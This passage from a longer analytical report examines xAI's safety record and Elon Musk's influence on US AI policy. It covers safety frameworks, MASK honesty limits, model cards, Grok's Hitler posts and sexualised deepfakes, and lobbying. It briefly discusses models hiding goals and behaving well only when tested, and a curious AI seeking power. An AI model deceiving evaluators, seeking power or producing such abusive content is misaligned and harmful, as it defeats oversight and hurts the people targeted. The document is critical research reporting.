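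His support for Trump suggests the opposite. Musk had endorsed him in July 2024, six weeks before the post, and the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The order used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP as SB 1047 and was the closest thing the country had to federal oversight of frontier models. Hetzner pointed out that the next president could easily undo it and that SB 1047 would partly make up for the loss. Musk may have endorsed the bill to preserve at state level what his candidate had promised to abolish in Washington, but he did not say so. He could also have supported Trump for other reasons without agreeing with him about AI. Still, he did not make AI regulation a condition of his support, though he was willing to upset some of his allies over it. If he thought AI had a real chance of ending civilisation, it is odd that the promise to repeal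 the order did not weigh more heavily with him.

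## Speed and safety at xAI

After the veto of SB 1047, xAI could largely decide for itself how much safety testing to do and how much of it to publish. Its choices matter to the counterweight argument, which works only if xAI is at least as careful as its rivals.

### Truth-seeking as a theory of safety

Since 2023, Musk has said that xAI should make powerful AI safe by building one that is "maximally truth-seeking" and curious about the universe. He argues that such an AI would want to keep people around, because a universe with humanity is more interesting than one without it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), its safety policy from June, still describes the company's mission this way. When Musk launched Grok 4.5 in July, he called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

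Musk also makes a narrower argument, that training an AI to say things it has reason to think are false teaches it to deceive. In July 2023 he said that a politically correct AI would be "incredibly dangerous", and gave HAL 9000 as his example. HAL's makers order it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and it ends up killing them. Most safety researchers would agree that training an AI to deceive is a bad idea, because a developer who can't trust a model's answers will struggle to check anything else about it.

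The larger claim is much weaker, because knowing what is true does not determine a system's goals. A doctor and a poisoner, for example, can know the same facts about arsenic. Bostrom made this point at length in *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended in 2014, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

Musk answers that a curious AI would value people because they are interesting. But biologists find mice interesting too, and breed them for experiments. A curious AI might learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone, or it might keep a few thousand people and use the rest of the planet for telescopes and computers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, raises two further problems in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). He writes that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably curious or reliably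 honest, and that a maximally curious AI would have a reason to take over, since more power would let it find out more.

Musk could reply that every goal proposed for a superintelligence has some flaw of this kind, and that curiosity is a better goal than maximising profit or clicks. That is a fair defence of curiosity as one aim among several, but it doesn't justify relying on it. xAI itself doesn't seem to rely on it. Its 2025 policies mention truth-seeking AI only as a tool to help the public understand events. To keep control of its models, the company uses ordinary methods such as training them not to deceive and testing whether they do.

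### How fast xAI builds

xAI's speed is easiest to see in Memphis. In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that the company would build a data centre there, called Colossus. Construction took 122 days, and the site was fully working by December. It needed up to 150 megawatts of electricity. While xAI was still negotiating with the city over the supply, it brought in 14 portable gas generators. By the following spring, volunteers flying over the site with thermal cameras had found at least 33 giving off heat. Environmental groups said that xAI was running them illegally without permits. The county granted a permit in July 2025.

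The company did much the same at a second site, Colossus 2. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained in a letter to Musk that xAI had again installed gas turbines without permits. He quoted an employee who called this "copying and pasting" the approach from the first site. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Colossus 2 had 59 turbines, with potential emissions far above the level at which federal law requires a permit. Many nearby residents are Black, and the area already has high rates of lung disease. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups had sued in April.

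The turbines are evidence of what xAI does when a rule would delay it, though they have nothing to do with existential risk. The company started the generators without waiting for permits and dealt with the permits later, whereas in 2017 Musk wanted AI developers to wait for a regulator's approval.

At the end of 2025 xAI bought a third building in the area, which would take its capacity to nearly 2 gigawatts, about thirteen times what the first site needed at its peak. It plans to run at least a million AI chips. By mid-2025 the company had raised about $22 billion, including $5 billion of debt. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, figures that include the social network X.

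xAI also developed its models quickly. When it presented Grok 4 in July 2025, co-founder Jimmy Ba said that Grok 2 had not existed twelve months earlier, as Hetzner reported. But xAI has not overtaken Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which still make the strongest public models. Musk described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus was Anthropic's strongest line until Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, in April 2026, so even by Musk's description xAI was a step behind. xAI has since released Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* describes as the company's most capable model. xAI now rents out some of its computing power to Anthropic.

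xAI's carelessness is less dangerous in one respect because its models trail the best ones. If a terrorist can already get help from a stronger model, or from one that anyone can download, a badly guarded Grok adds little risk. That excuse would no longer hold if xAI reached the frontier, and Musk is spending money to get it there.

### The Seoul promise and the safety frameworks

xAI started as a public benefit corporation, the same kind of company that Musk's wealth manager had registered for OpenAI in 2017. By May 2024 it had given up that status. Anthropic has it, and so has OpenAI's business since the restructuring of October 2025. It binds a company only loosely, mostly by allowing directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. Still, Musk's company dropped even this while he was in a public fight with OpenAI over its founding mission.

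In the same month, xAI and fifteen other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models by the next summit. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and xAI published a draft that day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies, including xAI, that had published such a policy by December 2025.

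xAI met the deadline with its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which committed it to very little. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development". Its safety limits were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example in brackets. One example limit was a score of 65% on a set of questions about hazardous biology, on which GPT-4 had scored 82%. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

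The update took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on 20 August, applied to current models and set two numerical limits for releasing one:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK.

The biology limit addresses a real danger. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify the steps at which someone making a biological or chemical weapon would most need help, and built filters to block questions about those steps. Stein-Perlman objected that xAI had not said whether the limit applied when users tried to trick the model. He also pointed out that an average is of little use here, because a user who finds one trick that works can use it every time.

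The honesty limit is much harder to defend. MASK tests a model by posing the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to give a false answer, and counts a contradiction as a lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of whether a model might pursue goals of its own, which is what people usually mean by losing control of AI. A model hiding such goals would also have good reason to behave well in a test.

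The 50% limit is also less strict than it seems, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied 63% of the time on MASK and was honest only 14% of the time. A model could pass while telling the truth in only a small minority of cases. That is an odd standard for xAI, given Musk's view that truthfulness will keep humanity safe.

xAI broke its own rule about a week later. It released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%. The company argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be reasonable grounds for releasing it, but the policy contained no such exceptions. The Information reported the breach that autumn and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". To be fair, xAI published the number, and that was how he found out.

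xAI had also softened its promises about emergencies. In the draft, it said that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe it "would immediately notify" the police or other relevant agencies, and would shut down a system that made the catastrophe much more likely. In August it said only that it "may" do these things.

xAI kept the two numerical limits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote in December to comply with a new California law, but removed them from the June 2026 version. The new version adds manipulation of the public as a category of risk and requires xAI to evaluate a model before releasing it. xAI now admits that frontier models can give real help to hackers, whereas the previous year it had said its own models were worse at hacking than a human professional. But xAI will go ahead whenever it judges the risks "acceptable", and it gives no figure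 for that. The old limits were poor, but outsiders could check whether xAI had kept to them.

### System cards

Leading laboratories normally publish a system card when they release a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) reported a week later that the company claimed to have tested the model but had given no details. Other laboratories had published cards late, but xAI appeared to have skipped the step.

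xAI published its first model card, for Grok 4, on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model and on the same day as the new framework. According to Stein-Perlman, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out. Days after xAI said it had added some, he found that the model still answered a plain request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. Soon afterwards, it stopped answering that request.

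He also noticed that xAI had changed the card. The original said the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Grok 4's hacking abilities. Within two days, xAI had removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the claim that outside tests had found the model less capable than a professional. There may be an innocent explanation, but readers could no longer tell who had done the testing.

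xAI's record then improved. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carries the date of that model's release, 17 November, and describes safety tests that the company ran beforehand. For a later model, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version to test, with a focus on catastrophic risk, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The company found that this model refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chat, even when users tried to trick it.

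Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that Grok 4.5 came out in July without a model card. This is weak evidence because the news site's writers appear to be AI programs. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* does exist, so at worst it was late. It covers tests of child safety, weapons questions, self-harm and political bias, and a revised version of MASK. The card for Grok 4.6 covers similar ground, though xAI writes that the card's "primary purpose" is to describe what the model can do.

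### What Grok did in public

In May 2025 Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide". xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and began publishing those instructions.

A worse failure followed two months later. Musk thought Grok's answers were too left-wing, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". On 8 July Grok attacked Jews on X, praised Hitler and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and said it would screen Grok's replies for hate speech before they appeared. It later explained that an update had given Grok old instructions for about 16 hours. Under those instructions, Grok was not to worry about offending people and was to match the tone of the post it was answering, so extremist posts got extremist replies. xAI removed the instructions and said that the underlying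 model was not at fault. Poland's government said it would report the company to the European Commission. On 14 July the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it is awkward for Musk's theory. If xAI had really built a model that cared about truth, a few lines of instructions would not have had it praising Hitler by the afternoon. The episode also exposed a problem with letting one man decide when an AI is being truthful. Musk saw Grok's political answers as errors and had his company correct them. He may have been right about some of them, but a company that corrects its model towards its owner's opinions can easily mistake agreement with him for accuracy.

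The deepfakes did more direct harm. From late December 2025, X users posted or found photographs of real people and asked Grok to undress them. According to WIRED, Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and children, which spread widely on X. xAI had given a huge audience a tool for editing other people's photographs without making sure it would refuse obvious abuse, so the company could not blame a coding error, as it had before.

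In January X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but anyone could still use the feature for free on Grok's own app and website. X later said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. At least 37 American state attorneys general wrote to demand better protection for women and children, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the many inquiries into the images, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. Companies list risks like this partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expected to lose access.

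Neither incident threatened humanity, and xAI's rivals also face serious cases, including lawsuits against OpenAI and Google by families who blame chatbots for suicides. But the deepfakes involved an obvious failure and a kind of abuse that was easy to predict. If xAI did not prevent that, there is little reason to trust it with dangers that are harder to predict.

### Grades

The most systematic comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Musk funded in 2015. Twice a year it collects evidence on the leading developers and asks independent experts to grade them. In the July 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI got an F and came seventh of nine, ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral. These are the grades for the five American companies:

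| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

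In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), seven months earlier, xAI had scored 1.17 and come fourth of eight. It already had Fs for current harms and existential safety. Its grades in the other four categories then all fell, and for the first time it did not answer the institute's questionnaire, though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did.

The reviewers credited xAI with some useful work on how people might misuse its models. They found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data on whether Grok could automate AI research, and saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Nobody at xAI had clear authority to stop a release, so the reviewers considered xAI's limits "effectively non-binding". They also noted a gap between what Musk says and what his company does. They found xAI "largely silent" on policy, apart from Musk's personal support for SB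 1047.

xAI did better than some rivals on one measure. It publishes some of the instructions it gives Grok, which Google and Meta do not do for their models. Anthropic publishes both its instructions and a description of how its model should behave.

The institute relies mostly on public documents, so it can't always distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that discloses little, though a company that ignores a questionnaire about that work is responsible if reviewers assume the worst. The grades also don't cover xAI's latest framework or Grok 4.5, which came out after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

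Even the leading companies scored no higher than a D+ for existential safety, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had replaced it. xAI's weakness on existential safety was therefore fairly ordinary, but the company did unusually little of the routine work, such as testing, staffing and assigning responsibility, that its American rivals were already doing.

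xAI has been more careless on nearly every measure here than the laboratories it was meant to balance, which seriously weakens the charitable reading of Musk. Its record also falls short of the race-avoidance principle he signed in 2017.

### The letter to SpaceX's investors

In May 2026, as SpaceX prepared to list on the stock market, a group of AI safety non-profits warned prospective investors about xAI. Two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, led the effort through their new organisation, Guidelight AI Standards. According to WIRED, they wrote that SpaceX had taken on "unpriced risks" by buying xAI, whose safety record might bring lawsuits, regulation and large future costs.

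The letter cited a Washington Post report that xAI, which had more than 1,200 employees, had only "two or three" people working on safety in January. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board", and that its incidents were "far out of proportion to its market share". The signatories wanted SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, given that it was now renting so much computing power to a rival. If so, they wanted a public plan for safety and governance.

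Adler and Hedley were former employees of xAI's main competitor, though Hedley had left in 2019. The letter is also not fully independent of the institute's grades, because Encode AI signed it and Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven reviewers for the July index. But the letter's central facts are easy to check, and the signatories acknowledged progress. xAI had recently expanded an agreement that lets the government test its models before release, and they wrote that xAI's record had not "foreclosed a better future for the company".

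SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED. Investors bought $75 billion of SpaceX shares in June, the full amount the company had reportedly hoped to raise. They may have judged that the rocket and satellite businesses mattered more, or that a poor safety record would not cost xAI much. If it would not, Musk has little financial reason to spend more on safety.

### xAI's defence

xAI has defended its approach mainly in its own policies. It argues that nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose AI, and that the methods engineers use in fields such as aerospace don't transfer easily. It also says that good tests are hard to build, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Researchers at other companies would accept both points. They are good reasons to be modest about what tests can prove, but they also count against using a single honesty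 test to decide whether a model is safe to release. And Musk himself has held up aviation as the model for regulating AI.

xAI is dismissive of the danger that Musk talks about most. Its 2025 and 2026 policies both refer to "speculation" that a superintelligent AI "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". Perhaps the company means only that nobody can describe such an event in detail, which is true. But this is an odd way for Musk's company to describe a danger he has warned of since 2014.

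xAI's most distinctive argument is that Grok works in the open. Millions of people can see what it writes on X, so the company can spot problems and fix them quickly. There is something to this. Outsiders noticed the Hitler posts at once, and xAI dealt with them within days, whereas a fault in private conversations might go unseen for months.

But public scrutiny catches only failures that have already happened and that people can see. It did not protect the women and children in the deepfakes, and it would not reveal someone privately using Grok to plan an attack. It also relies on learning from mistakes, which Musk had told the governors would be too dangerous with AI.

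## Musk in the Trump administration

For about four months in 2025, Musk worked for the American government while running xAI. He could put his views on AI directly to the president, so the period is a good test of how much he wanted the regulation he had been calling for.

Musk influenced a decision only if it would probably have gone differently without him; being close to the president is not enough. If he knew about a decision and could have objected but didn't, he acquiesced in it.

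### The donations and the government job

Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. He then spent about $277 million on Trump and other Republican candidates, mostly through America PAC, a group he had set up, and became the largest donor of the election. A week after winning, Trump announced that Musk would help lead a Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which would look for spending, staff and regulations to cut.

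Musk served as a special government employee, a temporary adviser who may work up to 130 days a year and does not need Senate approval. He kept his companies, and the White House left it to him to step aside when he had a conflict of interest. His exact authority was unclear. White House lawyers told a court in February 2025 that he had no formal power to make decisions, but Trump told Congress in March that Musk headed DOGE.

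Musk's government job cost him money. Tesla faced protests and falling sales, and its profit for the first quarter of 2025 was 71% lower than a year earlier. Musk left the administration at the end of May. Days later he called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because of the debt it would add. The dispute, which was not about AI, escalated on 5 June, when the two men insulted each other online for hours and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts.

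Musk and Trump reconciled gradually. By September 2026, Musk was standing beside Trump after a White House technology meeting, talking about jobs and health care. When he said "AI" instead of Trump's new term, "super intelligence", he corrected himself with "SI, pardon me", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Corrects Himself From AI to SI* (2026).

### What safety advocates hoped for

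After the election, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was the most prominent safety advocate to express hope about Musk. When the journalist Parmy Olson asked him on a panel whether Musk's views could shape Trump's approach to AI, he answered "I hope so" (Nextgov, *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation*, 2024). He thought leaders needed to learn about the dangers but would not need persuading that a "weird machine species" should not replace them. *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024) reported Tegmark's view that Musk's influence could lead to more safety standards.

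PYMNTS's *Musk’s Influence on AI Safety Could Lead to Stricter Standards* quotes Tegmark as saying it was "not completely implausible" that Musk could persuade Trump to control AI. Tegmark's main evidence was Musk's support for SB 1047, a bill that most of the industry opposed. Musk had funded Tegmark's institute, which may have made Tegmark more inclined to think well of him, but Musk's support for the bill made this a reasonable guess.

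Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) noted that Trump supporters who disliked "woke" AI saw Musk as an ally against burdensome rules. Musk had given both supporters and opponents of regulation reason for optimism by warning about extinction and complaining about liberal chatbots, often in the same interview.

The government's AI Safety Institute was an obvious place for Musk to have influence. Adam Aft, a technology lawyer, told Fortune (2024) that the institute was among the parts of President Biden's AI policy that Trump was most likely to eliminate. Fortune suggested that if the institute survived, Trump might put people in charge who feared AI as a long-term threat to humanity, and mentioned Musk as someone who had talked about such dangers.

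In December Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks opposed most AI regulation. Musk may have recommended him, since the two had worked together at the payments company PayPal, but Sacks had also raised money for Trump and did not need Musk's help to be noticed.

### Biden's order and its replacement

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government and otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments, as Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* recounts. Musk did not cause the repeal, which the Republicans had promised in a draft platform released five days before he endorsed Trump. He does not seem to have defended the order, then or later.

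Three days later Trump signed a replacement order that made American "dominance" in AI the goal. He told officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal, and gave Sacks and two other advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The new order contained no safety requirements to replace the old ones.

One part of the new policy does sound like Musk. The January order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", and in July Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking", a phrase Musk had used about xAI since 2023. By July he had left the government and fallen out with Trump, so he probably did not help write the order, though officials may well have picked up the idea from him. Even if they did, he influenced policy on the political neutrality of chatbots, not on existential risk.

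### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023 to test frontier models and develop ways to measure their dangers. Its director left in February 2025. That month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

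Musk's work at DOGE threatened the institute more directly than the speech did. DOGE was pushing agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little legal protection. Many of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new. News outlets reported in February that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, though it seems to have dismissed far fewer.

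If the institute lost staff this way, Musk shares the responsibility, but he was cutting new employees everywhere, and there is no sign that he singled the institute out or tried to protect it. He could probably have exempted an office of a few dozen people just by asking, and the institute provided the kind of insight without enforcement that he had recommended to Rishi Sunak in 2023.

In early June 2025, days after Musk left, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and on helping American companies. The body survived, and in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements under which CAISI would test frontier models before their release (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Musk doesn't appear to have been involved in that decision, beyond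 xAI's willingness to take part.

### Stargate and the Abu Dhabi data centre

On 21 January 2025 Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle. The new company planned to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI over four years. Musk attacked it on X within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote, claiming that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong. Trump told reporters that the criticism did not bother him, because Musk hated one of the people in the deal.

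Musk's post was unusually defiant for a presidential adviser on his second day. He complained only about the financing and did not warn that half a trillion dollars of computing power would speed up a dangerous race. His own company was spending as fast as it could on the same kind of data center in Memphis.

He tried to change policy again in May. The Wall Street Journal reported that he objected to a plan for OpenAI to help build an enormous data centre in Abu Dhabi, and told officials at the Emirati company involved that Trump would not approve it unless xAI was included. The White House looked into his complaint and went ahead without xAI. A rival stood to gain from both of the policies Musk failed to change.

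### AI inside DOGE

Musk had authority over how DOGE used AI, and his staff used it widely. According to press reports, they ran sensitive Education Department data through AI software to look for spending to cut. Officials also planned to use a language model to sort federal workers' replies to an email asking what they had done the previous week.

The best-documented case is at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a program that asked a language model which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the code in June 2025. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model misread some, listing contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. Lavingia agreed there were mistakes and said people were supposed to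 check the results.

Reuters reported in May that DOGE staff were also using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data, and had encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it before the department had approved it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed anyone towards a particular product. If the report was right, Musk's staff were giving his company an advantage over other suppliers, and possibly access to information those suppliers could not see.

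Musk's staff used AI to help decide which services veterans would lose before checking that it could read a contract. This was far less cautious than the approach he had urged on the governors in 2017, though none of this posed an existential risk.

### What Musk chose to fight about

Musk was willing to disagree publicly with others in Trump's camp. In December 2024 he defended visas for skilled foreign workers against many of Trump's supporters, and Trump sided with him. The dispute had begun over the appointment of an Indian-born AI adviser. In April 2025 Musk called Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, "dumber than a sack of bricks" over tariffs.

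Musk was still worried about AI. In March 2025 he appeared on the podcast of Senator Ted Cruz, who would soon lead the effort to stop states from regulating AI. Musk repeated his usual estimate that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI annihilating humanity. During those months he apparently did not publicly ask for any federal rule or agency to reduce that chance.

His defenders can say that Trump had hired him to cut spending, and that an adviser who owned an AI company would have looked corrupt if he had also tried to write the rules for AI. That would be a respectable reason for silence, but he did not apply it consistently, as Stargate and Abu Dhabi show. He may also have raised the danger with Trump in private, as he says he did with Obama. If so, it had no visible effect on policy, and he has said little about it since.

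The evidence suggests that Musk went along with the administration on AI safety during his months in government. Trump and Sacks would probably have repealed Biden's order and played down safety regardless of who advised them. There is no good evidence that Musk tried to persuade them to keep some of the order, though he had a better chance than anyone of succeeding.

### The ban on state AI laws

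Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, came under active debate just as Musk was leaving the administration. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Because there were no comparable federal rules, the clause would have left frontier developers with almost no AI-specific laws to follow. It would also have prevented California from trying again with a bill like SB 1047.

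The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the investor Marc Andreessen argued on X for the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Musk does not appear to have joined them. He had a financial interest in the Senate's draft, because it combined the ban with $500 million in new money for rural internet access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that this could bring millions of dollars to his satellite internet service, Starlink.

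Musk then spent much of June urging Congress to reject the whole bill. He attacked its cost but seems not to have mentioned the AI clause. The ban would have been easy for him to oppose, since many conservatives already disliked it and it contradicted what he had said about regulation for years. MarketBeat's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* describes how others defeated it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, worked with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, Republican governors and activists joined them, and the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

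On 11 December 2025, after Congress had again rejected preemption, Trump signed an order to "check the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States" until there was a national standard, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposed the order, blamed Sacks for it and did not mention Musk. xAI sued California over one of its AI laws the same month, which suggests that Musk would not have objected to the order. But a company can oppose one state AI law without opposing all of them, and Musk has apparently never said whether he opposes them all.

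### The executive order of May 2026

A year after Musk left the government, reports began to credit him with more influence over AI policy than he had shown while working there. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on the afternoon of 21 May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find ways into computer systems, and the company had held it back from general release.

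Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the leaked draft. It mostly concerned the government's own defences, such as hiring security staff and setting up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. For AI companies it offered a voluntary procedure:

- A developer could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test run by the National Security Agency.
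- If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before release.
- Officials and selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, could then look for weaknesses and fix them before the public had the model.

The draft stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Its proposal was far weaker than the regulator Musk had described in 2017, and close to the "insight" he said governments should gain first. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the draft.

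There were sensible objections. Ninety days is a long time in AI, and a developer that took part would release its model later than one that did not. Officials could favour some companies by choosing them as early partners. A voluntary system might also become compulsory later, a worry Sacks raised with Trump by phone on Thursday morning. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

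Musk's role is disputed. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the order. Fortune (2026) also named the three men as leaders of the last-minute push, and the Washington Post reported that calls from all three convinced Trump. Musk replied on X that this was false, writing that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

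Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. This is compatible with Musk's account, because Trump might have decided on Thursday morning and called him before noon. Semafor's and the Post's accounts contradict Musk's. They rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to blame outsiders for an embarrassing day, while Musk had an obvious reason to deny blocking a safety measure.

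Sacks's part in the delay is much better established than Musk's. Frazier and Rozenshtein give a full account of it without naming Musk, and one of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Musk's influence may have been decisive, but nobody has shown that it was.

His denial is also awkward because, if Musk really did not know what was in the order, he was paying little attention to something he had been requesting for years. Axios had published details of the order that week, and it was the administration's most serious attempt so far to examine frontier models before their release.

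Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. The original period was 90 days, and the companies had reportedly wanted it cut to 14. The calls in May, whoever made them, therefore delayed the policy by 12 days and may have helped to weaken it.

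### The proposal for an industry regulator

The stronger evidence of influence comes from the late summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a regulator that would set safety standards for high-risk AI models. He modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the American brokerage firms that fund it. The administration was still debating the proposal at the start of September, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

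On 17 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had each spoken to Trump about the plan in recent weeks. They opposed it and urged him to keep his light-touch approach, according to a summary of the report in *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator* (Abdullahi, 2026). They worried that the new body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trump did not go ahead with the plan. Musk had denied the May story within a day, but he does not seem to have denied this one.

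Their worry was fair, because an industry-funded regulator is an obvious candidate for regulatory capture, and the three leading laboratories would have had the most expertise to offer and the most to gain from shaping its standards. Musk could have objected on principle, because he has feared since 2015 that one or two companies would control AI. He could also have objected because xAI was behind those three companies and had the poorest safety record of the large American developers, so strict standards would have been hardest for it to meet.

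By the Journal's account, Musk argued instead for leaving things as they were. If he had disliked only the idea of rivals regulating xAI, he could have asked Trump for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which he had been recommending since 2017. He would have had allies, since Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, both wanted stronger oversight, according to a Korean summary of the Journal's report (정, 2026, *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*).

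Trump needed little persuading to drop the regulator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that in mid-September he had dismissed the idea of a slowdown two days after Musk and other executives called for one. But he had let his officials debate the regulator for weeks, and three of the country's most powerful businessmen separately told him to abandon it, so their advice probably mattered. Zuckerberg may have had more influence than Musk. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reported that the voluntary accord Trump announced at the end of the month originated with Zuckerberg.

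## How xAI has responded to laws and codes that bind it

xAI has signed part of a European code, published the safety policy that California requires of frontier developers, and sued three states over other laws. One hypothesis is that xAI accepts rules about catastrophic risk and fights rules about copyright, disclosure and discrimination.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and the first of these duties applied from 2 August 2025. On 10 July the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet them. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which takes less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance another way.

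The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The first offers a standard form for documenting a model, and the second offers practical ways to comply with EU copyright law. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models, and describes how to manage the most serious risks from them.

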